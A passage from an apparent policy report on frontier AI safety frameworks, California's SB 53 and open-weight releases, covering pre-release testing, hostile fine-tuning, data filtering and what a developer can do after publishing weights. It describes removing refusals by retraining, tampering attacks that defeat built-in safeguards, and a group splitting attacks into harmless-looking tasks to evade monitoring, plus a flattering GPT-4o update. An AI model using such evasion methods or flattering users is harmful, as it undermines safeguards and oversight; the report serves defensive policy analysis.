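OpenAI asks for stricter tests before publishing weights, though it does not set a separate standard for publishing them. Its testers are supposed to match the access that attackers will have, which includes fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release the weights. Publishing the weights of a model that OpenAI already hosts can also trigger a new review if the old reports on capabilities and safeguards would no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI also lists releasing weights among the conditions of access that could vary between users. For instance, it could give the weights only to a few trusted laboratories, which would preserve some control as long as none of them leaked the file.

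Anthropic's policy has no rule on publishing weights. The closest provision is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. For models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A downloaded copy of published weights is not stolen, and it is not a product surface in the ordinary sense of a service that the company runs. On a literal reading, then, a developer could publish the weights of a very dangerous model without making any argument about the people who downloaded them. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant this. More likely, it didn't think to cover the case because it has no plans to publish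 weights.

Other companies' releases can also loosen these promises. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may also justify going ahead by citing risks that other companies' models already pose, but its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve if that argument plays a major role. One company's release of a dangerous model could therefore change what another company lets customers do with its own model, even if that model's weights never left the company's servers.

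### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, and the maximum penalty for breaking it is the same as for failing to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document for this purpose instead of just submitting their old frameworks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. In it, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had also separated its compliance framework from its own safety policy five months earlier. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents a new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling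 Policy remains voluntary.

It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In its Governance Framework, which it is subject to under California law, it describes the same cyber capabilities as "Tier 3" and does not promise to halt. In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer. Anyone who thought that was too little could cite the promise in the Preparedness Framework, but could not point to a similar one in the Governance Framework.

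The line between binding and voluntary frameworks may not be entirely clear. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary documents fit that description fairly well. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and its binding one refers readers to an appendix of the other for details of how it makes deployment decisions. A court would probably still accept the document the company chose, since SB 53 requires only one framework and lets the company write it. But the ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to every document, including voluntary ones. A company that claimed in its voluntary policy to monitor a model, knowing that it didn't, could be liable for the claim without being liable for failing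 to monitor.

The two OpenAI documents also cover different models. The Governance Framework applies to models above the legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework applies based on what a model can do. A small open-weight model with dangerous capabilities could therefore fall under only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

The main commitments in OpenAI's Governance Framework sort as follows:

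| Part | What OpenAI commits to | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Put models through "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment | Release-time |
| 2.5 | Hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Release-time |
| 2.5 | Document why the risk is acceptable | Release-time |
| 2.5 | Implement "appropriate safety mitigations" | Conditional |
| 2.5 | Use "a variety of techniques", including post-launch monitoring, to see if more is needed | Conditional |
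| 2.6 | Maintain a plan for responding to incidents | Continuing, without control |
| 2.6 | Investigate incidents, including "the root cause, scope, and impact" | Conditional |
| 2.6 | "If necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents" | Conditional |
| 2.6 | Report incidents to the authorities if the law requires it | Conditional |
| 3 | Protect "unreleased model weights" | Release-time |
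| 4 | Write a report on each model | Release-time |
| 4 | Update it on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the risk is no longer acceptable | Conditional |
| 4 | Decide every six months whether to update it for the most capable models | Continuing, without control |
| 7 | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Continuing, without control |
| 7 | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Continuing, without control |

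In total, OpenAI's framework makes five release-time commitments, four continuing ones and six conditional ones. None depends on control of the weights, though the commitment on investigating incidents comes close because, unlike the Code, it isn't limited to the best of the company's knowledge. It is conditional only because OpenAI writes earlier in the same part that it investigates and remedies incidents "as appropriate". Anyone adapting the framework for a company that publishes weights should move "as appropriate" next to the commitment it limits.

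### A company that promised to monitor all its models

Suppose a large developer writes in its published framework, "We monitor all our frontier models for misuse, ban offenders and suspend a model if its safeguards fail." The statement is true, and the company has so far hosted all its models. Then it publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In this sentence, the company promises monitoring, banning and suspending. After it releases the weights, it can do these only on its own servers. The sentence doesn't limit the promises to those servers, so all three depend on control of the weights.

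The company breaks the first promise as soon as someone runs a copy privately. It breaks the third only once the safeguards fail, and any downloader with some skill can make them fail.

The company would also face this problem in its transparency report. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the report is due at release and must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework for that model. Leaving out monitoring would give the attorney general a reason to ask about it, while claiming to monitor the model would be misleading.

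The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not specify whether an unmonitored model counts as one violation or each broken promise counts separately. The company might reply that "our frontier models" meant the models it runs. That argument could succeed, but SB 53 requires the framework to apply to the developer's frontier models, and a model the company trained and published is still one of them. Good faith would not be a defense either, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only the ban on misleading statements, not the duty to comply with the framework.

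The company could have avoided all of this by amending its framework before it published the weights. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic welcomed the law because it keeps companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly. The 30 days are not a safe harbour, though. If the company changed its framework on Monday, published the weights on Tuesday and posted the new text a month later, its website would still carry a promise of monitoring that the company wasn't doing during that month.

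### Wording that avoids the contradiction

Existing documents contain several ways to write a promise that a developer can still keep after publishing its model weights. The simplest is to limit the promise to what the developer still holds, as OpenAI and SB 53 do by referring only to "unreleased" weights. A sample framework from METR (2025) also adopts the Code's exemption for models weaker than an available open-weight model.

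A framework can also tie safeguards to the form of release. OpenAI promises mitigations that take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy", a phrase that also appears in the Code. The phrase protects the company, but readers of its framework cannot work out which safeguards a published model would get.

A company can also list techniques without promising any particular one. OpenAI names several ways it may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, user feedback, the press, and activity on or off its platform. If a downloaded model lacks automated monitoring, OpenAI could still learn of an incident through the other channels.

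Anthropic uses a fourth method in its Risk Reports. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. A developer that had published its weights could keep this promise indefinitely, because it only requires honesty about what has changed, but it also gives the company more freedom than a regulator might like.

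New York's law makes such loose wording riskier, but the company in the example could have been more precise. It could have written that it monitors use, bans offenders and suspends models "on the services we operate". It could then have added that it publishes weights only if the risk is acceptable in tests that switch off every safeguard a downloader can remove. The first sentence would be a conditional duty, and the second a substantive release-time duty. The second would also rule out some releases that the looser wording allows, so a company may hesitate to write it.

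### Why the safeguards assume a host

Some critics think that closed companies have written their own business model into the standard for everyone. The history gives them some support. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, eleven other companies followed, and these frameworks then served as a foundation for regulation, including California's. In SB 53, the legislature describes frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established, and it requires each new one to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". OpenAI is now urging Congress to base a federal law on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common. AI Frontiers complains that developers of open models face uncertain liability and have little to guide them except unsettled standards and customs that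 come mainly from closed companies.

The other explanation is that these safeguards currently work best against misuse. AI Frontiers concedes much of this, accepting that restricting access to the weights and filtering inputs and outputs "measurably lower risk across several categories" for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Astra figures also fit this explanation. OpenAI has published model weights, but it did not trust trained refusals alone for its most dangerous model.

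The best way to decide between the two would be to compare these frameworks with those of companies that mainly publish weights, but those companies had written much less. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that Meta had released its Llama 4 weights without any public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code, which requires a framework, and Meta will now have to summarise its risk assessments if it publishes a model above California's threshold.

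Mistral's scheme counts against the critics' argument. If only closed companies' commercial interests explained such safeguards, they should be rarer among companies that publish weights, yet Mistral, one of the best-known publishers, chose a safeguard that anyone who downloads its models could ignore. Tse and colleagues found similar assumptions in a Chinese framework, as described earlier. But Mistral also sells hosted access, so its scheme may show only that a company writes rules for the part of its business it can control.

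This evidence suggests that closed companies rely heavily on control-dependent safeguards against misuse, but it does not yet show that they rely on them more than developers that publish their weights. Effectiveness probably explains most of the choice of safeguards, but not the gaps in the wording. Filters may well be the best defence for a hosted model, but that does not explain why Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation mentions product surfaces and theft but not publication. The three state laws did not simply adopt the companies' preferences, since none of them requires filters, bans or monitoring of users.

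A safety framework for a developer that publishes its weights would need to focus mostly on the decision to release them. AI Frontiers objects to precaution but would accept such rules if they proved necessary: outside evaluation before release, sharing the findings with government institutes, and a documented decision that accounts for known and foreseeable risks. It calls these obligations "relatively straightforward", and a developer can meet all of them while it still holds the only copy of the weights.

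## Meeting the release-time obligations: evaluating a model that cannot be recalled

A developer can always perform its release-time duties, because it still holds the only copy of the weights, but it may perform them badly. A host that misjudges its model can later add a filter or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while a publisher has to find the fault before the first download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says this irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important". Seventeen of the 41 duties in the EU's Code fall due by release, and eight of those require assessing the model's risks and deciding whether to accept them.

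### Choosing what to test

Other people can turn published weights into many different models, so Tse and colleagues recommend assessing the whole range of versions they could make. They sort these people by skill and resources. Ordinary users run what they find online, skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can rework it thoroughly. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. Testing only what an average user could do alone would underestimate the danger, because that user could download a model whose safeguards a professional team had already removed.

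The developer also has to choose which dangers to test for. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They did not test for AI self-improvement because the model was not close to a dangerous level in that area. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. A developer subject to California's or New York's law could not omit it, because both laws define catastrophic risk to include a model evading human control.

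A developer that wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of its model has to filter the data before training. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed. It might then have to retrain the model from scratch. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to estimate in advance how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models get larger.

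Test results go out of date too. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. A company that has hosted a model for months and then decides to publish the weights can't rely on its old results alone.

Whoever tests the model needs its weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), technical staff rate the available techniques and consider two especially important: curating the training data, which reduces the risk, and audits with full access to the model, which measure it. They call their ratings best guesses, but they describe testing a model after hostile fine-tuning as "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

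### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train gpt-oss-120b much further. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods.

They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. They trained another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles like those in hacking contests. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest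 hosted models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

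The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model mostly failed in general ways, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early, and more training in hacking did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts to have a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. A well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts offline, but would risk discovery on a live system.

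OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after the hostile training. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study has weaknesses that could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But a real attacker might have got further than they did, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Attackers also have more time. OpenAI tested the techniques of August 2025, and the weights are still in circulation, so anyone can apply newer methods to them.

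Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

### Why tests of the safeguarded model say little

One biology test in the gpt-oss study used long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score showed that its safeguards were active but not what it knew. After the hostile training, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

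*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safeguards survive this kind of treatment. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted a result only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, to make sure that the altered model was still useful to an attacker.

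All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. In smaller trials, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.86 or higher. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as a business might do to adapt a model to its own work, weakened the safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case score of one ready-made model by 0.12, but that model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended version. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, with one cutting a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence may stop accidental damage or a casual attacker, but the developer of a dangerous model has to plan for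 determined attackers.

These results concern refusals, and the scores measure how readily a model complies and how convincing its answers are, not whether its advice would work. A small model with no safeguards may agree to help with a weapon but lack the ability to do so. To judge the danger, a developer needs to both remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do, as in OpenAI's method.

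Government tests of published models have mostly left the models' built-in safeguards in place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 this way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. CAISI describes these safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

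AISI's cyber testers had a similar experience in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely did not impede their evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also notes that AISI made no special effort to elicit either model's full capabilities, so AISI probably underestimated those capabilities slightly.

A duty to "evaluate the model" can require quite different amounts of work, depending on whether it covers modified versions. A publisher that tests only the version it uploads misses the modified versions that a serious misuser would run instead. The EU's Code comes close to ruling out such limited testing by requiring evaluators to match the skills of likely attackers. California's law requires only summaries of the assessments a developer has made, so readers should check which version the developer tested.

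### Models that never learned the dangerous material

If people can train refusals away, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter worked in two stages. A list of key terms picked out suspicious documents, and a small language model then decided which of those to remove. The second stage kept many harmless biology texts in the data and used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the list picked out, about 8% of the main training data.

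The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on general tests. On a harder version of a biology test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, less than a tenth as many. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

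However, a filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Adding the scrambling defence helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the information may not gain much from the model.

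They are also modest about the 10,000 steps. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands, and Casper and colleagues estimate that the computing for such attacks costs tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get, though nobody has yet measured how much protection that gives. The biology texts in this experiment came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble.

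OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After training both to stop refusing, they found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies are consistent, because halving some of the data is much milder than removing nearly all of it. They suggest that a developer cannot claim credit for filtering without saying how much it filtered and testing whether that worked.

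It is also uncertain how far the method extends. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and too lightly trained to compete even with other open models of their size, and answering multiple-choice questions about biology is very different from building a weapon. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity as an open problem because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to defend it. This matters to publishers because recent worries about open-weight models have mostly been about hacking.

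### Comparing the model with what people can already download

Defenders of open release have a good reply, which is that a developer should be judged by the risk its release adds. Suppose the worst-case test shows that a stripped model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. If an equally capable model has been on Hugging Face for months, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

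OpenAI accepted part of this argument. In its model card, it asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so OpenAI expected the release to add little. Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of testing on a comparison with existing models. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below them would get much lighter checks.

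How much a newly released model adds depends heavily on the baseline. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets towards working attacks on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 about 21% on it and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August with a reported score of 54%, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That is more than double the score of GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. GLM-5.3 would seem to add nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders, so a criminal could not have used it.

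A fair baseline is therefore what a misuser could actually obtain, with whatever safeguards are still in force. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it. That assumption was generous and would be harder to defend for today's best-protected hosted models. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by months, and AISI regards that lag as time for defenders to prepare. Publishing a model's weights ends that period, which a comparison with closed models alone would ignore.

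The baseline also rises quickly. The best ExploitBench score for an open-weight model went from about 21% to 32% to 54% in the summer of 2026. CAISI measured the first two scores, for GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model. Z.AI measured the third itself, but its own score for GLM-5.2, 24%, was close to CAISI's. A developer that compares each model only with the previous release can judge every increase in risk acceptable while the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering absolute as well as added risk so that small increases in open models don't add up to a High or Critical level.

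Added risk works best as a second test, after the worst-case one. It is a strong argument for releasing a model that is no better than those already available for download, but a weak one for releasing a model that is better than all of them. It also carries little weight under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Time and money

The Code indicates at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about four weeks. Published figures for parts of the work vary enormously:

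| Work | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data in *Deep Ignorance* | About 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Hostile fine-tuning in the same study | About 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips |
| Making the datasets and tests used there | More than $200,000 |
| Computing budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study | Seven figures in dollars |
| One AISI run of a 32-step simulated network attack | About $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
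| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Finished 22 days after the release |

Running a finished test is cheap. AISI averaged ten runs for each model on its simulated network, which would cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 at the developer's prices. Making good tests and imitating a capable attacker are expensive. For one new biology test, Wallace and colleagues had experts with doctorates write up laboratory procedures that could not be found online, then checked the procedures and kept 52. Another 12 experts answered questions about them to provide a human baseline. The seven-figure sum in the table is the imagined attacker's budget, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount.

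Hossain and colleagues have released their tests as a free toolkit that runs a chosen set of attacks on any model from a single script. A small developer could use it to check whether its model's refusals survive those attacks, but would still need experts to assess what the model can do in a laboratory once its refusals are removed.

Developers face commercial pressure to move faster. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Two weeks is half the period in the Code, which Z.AI has not signed, though the company may well have begun testing before the announcement.

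### Documenting the result and deciding

A useful record of this work would name the versions tested, the attacker's assumed skill and budget, the models used for comparison and the date, because all of these affect the conclusion. A refusal rate alone omits nearly all the information needed for the release decision. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, and that developers should report this uncertainty. AISI has written a checklist of questions for the same purpose.

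Tse and colleagues use three zones for the release decision. A model is in the green zone, and ready for full publication, only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first or by hosting the model while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

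The tampering results make the green zone narrower than it looks. Under a rule like the Code's, a developer has to withhold a dangerous model if fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. No defence that Hossain and colleagues tested would meet that requirement, and filtering the training data would meet it only in some fields and against some attackers. A robustness requirement that applies before release can therefore act as a ban on publishing the weights of a model that is dangerous without its safeguards, even if the requirement never mentions open weights.

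OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss fits this pattern. The company did not show that the model's refusals would last, and its own researchers removed them. It published the weights because the model stayed below the High level even without the refusals. In practice, a strict robustness rule therefore limits how capable a published model may be, and more models will reach that limit as capabilities improve. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach High, and thought safe releases would then need new methods.

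GLM-5.3 is the hardest recent case. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present it as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through the company's servers followed, and the weights came last. A month after publication, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and does not publish its weights, and they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. But their result is consistent with other research on built-in refusals.

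Two more weeks of strengthening those refusals could have made the hosted version safer, but would have made little difference to anyone willing to retrain the weights. Staged release helps a developer that plans to publish its weights only if the early stages can lead it to withhold them. A robustness duty still applies at release, but its entry should note the capability level above which a developer can comply only by not publishing.

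## What a developer can still do after publication

Even a careful developer will sometimes release a model and then learn of a fault that its tests missed. A developer that hosts the model can monitor how people use it, patch it, switch it off or cut off a particular customer. Once a developer has published the weights, it keeps only a weaker form of each power, which works mainly on people who want to cooperate.

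| Function | What a host does | What a publisher can still do | What the publisher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads logs of requests and answers, linked to accounts | Follows forums, repositories, bug reports and whatever cloud companies pass on | Sight of private use |
| Patching | Replaces the model for everyone | Issues a new version | The power to make anyone install it |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Deletes its download page and asks others to delete theirs | The power to stop existing copies |
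| Revoking access | Closes an account | Ends a licence, if the licence allows it | The power to stop the person |

### Monitoring

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group had used the model to target about thirty organisations, splitting its attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Over about ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Anthropic could reconstruct what the group had done because the instructions had passed through its servers.

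A developer that has published its model weights usually learns of misuse later, and from someone else. In June 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described in a paper how they had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use, on one of Meta's early Llama models. Reuters reported on the paper that November. Meta replied that its terms forbade any such use. However, it had no way to observe the researchers' work and might never have learned of it if they had not disclosed it.

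Repositories let the original developer search for modified versions more systematically. People who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site lists these versions on the original model's page. The developer can download the popular ones and test them for dangerous abilities that its own tests missed. But the list includes only versions whose makers chose to upload and label them.

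Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b may include repeat downloads by automated systems that fetch the same file every time they start, while a cloud company may download the model once and serve thousands of customers.

Bug reports are better evidence. With them, a developer that publishes its weights may know nearly as much about ordinary faults as one that hosts its model, because users such as a hospital whose downloaded model gives wrong doses want the developer to know. Bug reports are less useful for detecting misuse, since someone using the model to write malware wants to keep that from the developer.

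Cloud companies that serve the model to their own customers see the most of how it is used outside the developer's servers. The developer can ask them to report signs of misuse, and can write this into a commercial agreement if it has one. But a company that downloaded the weights under a standard public licence usually has no duty to give the developer information, and its privacy commitments to customers may limit what it can share. A developer that also hosts the model can check its own logs for hints about what downloaders are attempting, although anyone who wants to conceal misuse has good reason to avoid that service.

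The absence of misuse is the hardest thing for a developer to establish after publishing model weights. The developer can search public forums, but finding no misuse there reveals very little about what happens on private machines. If it hosted the model instead, it could search its own logs, and finding no attacks would be some evidence, though imperfect, that its safeguards were working.

### Patching

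On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI says it responded first, late on Sunday, by changing the standing instructions that the model received before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day, ending four days after the release, because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

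A developer can still recommend new standing instructions and post corrected weights, but users decide whether to adopt them. In September 2025, after users complained that its V3.1 model mixed Chinese with English and produced stray characters, DeepSeek released a corrected model, V3.1-Terminus, and moved users of its own app and API to it. People running V3.1 on their own machines had to download several hundred gigabytes to get the correction, and could choose to keep the old model.

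Some corrections reach users automatically. Widely used software for running models fetches the weights from Hugging Face by name and, when it is online, checks whether the publisher has changed the file. If the publisher replaces the file under the same name, users get the new version when they restart the software, unless they work offline, request a specific version or keep a separate copy. Engineers often request a specific version because an unannounced change could break their product, so even cooperative users may install a patch late.

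How much a developer can still do to correct a published model depends on the kind of fault. If the model gives dangerous medical advice by accident, most people would want the correction, and a clear announcement would reach many of them. A correction that closes a jailbreak is much less useful, because people who want to use the jailbreak will keep the old file. Announcing the correction may also reveal the weakness to them.

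Users of a hosted model cannot refuse a patch, though some would like to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. People who download a model can keep the version they have, and researchers value being able to repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights. This permanence is one of the main reasons people want open weights, but it also prevents developers from forcing a safety patch onto downloaded copies.

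### Withdrawal

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it completely, though this sometimes cuts off more users than necessary. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so, as Khawam recounts, it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

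Weights can keep circulating even if the developer withdraws them soon after publication, as happened with WizardLM-2. Researchers at Microsoft published the weights of this family of models on 15 April 2024 and took them down within about a day. They apologised, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output, and said they would release the models again after completing it. By then other people had copies, which they reposted on Hugging Face, and commercial services later offered the largest published version to their customers. The Apache 2.0 licence allowed all of this.

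Microsoft withdrew the model because a test was missing, and had not reported finding anything dangerous. If it had found a danger, it might have tried harder to recover the copies. A publisher may have only hours to withdraw a popular model's weights before they spread.

Deleting a model's page can also disrupt people the developer did not mean to affect. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its pages from Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Software that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until its users switched to a copy someone else had posted, but people who had saved the file were unaffected.

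In late 2025, Google removed Gemma, one of its open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of rape against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and the weights remained available for download. The removal did not change existing copies, which could still make up the same accusation.

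This closed one channel to the model but left the weights available for download. It made sense if the problem was that members of the public were mistaking a developers' tool for a reference work, since few of them would download the weights. It would not have kept a dangerous model from skilled users, who could still download it. Anyone logging or reporting that a company "pulled" an open-weight model should therefore specify which channel the company closed.

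### Revoking access

A host cuts off a customer by closing the account, which makes the next request fail. The customer may come back under another name or through a reseller, so hosts also look for signs that a new account belongs to someone they have already banned. They need logs to do this, so revocation depends partly on monitoring.

After publication, a developer can at most end a person's legal permission to use the model, and whether it can do so depends on the licence it chose before release. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Apache licence that covered WizardLM-2 describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. Google's terms for Gemma at the time reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Google had no technical means of doing this to a file on someone else's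 computer.

Ending a licence can be effective against an established company, because continuing to use the model would expose the company to a lawsuit and its customers might object. The same step is almost useless against a criminal, who has already accepted much greater legal risks.

The legal basis is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, whose values are set by a training process rather than written by a person. If copyright does not apply, a publisher would have to rely on a contract, which someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to.

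### The 96-hour rule in California's AI Transparency Act

For about two months in 2026, California's AI Transparency Act required some developers to revoke licences. The Act is a labelling law meant to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. It has no compute or revenue threshold and does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It is easy to confuse with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has a similar name and a neighbouring place in the state's Business and Professions Code.

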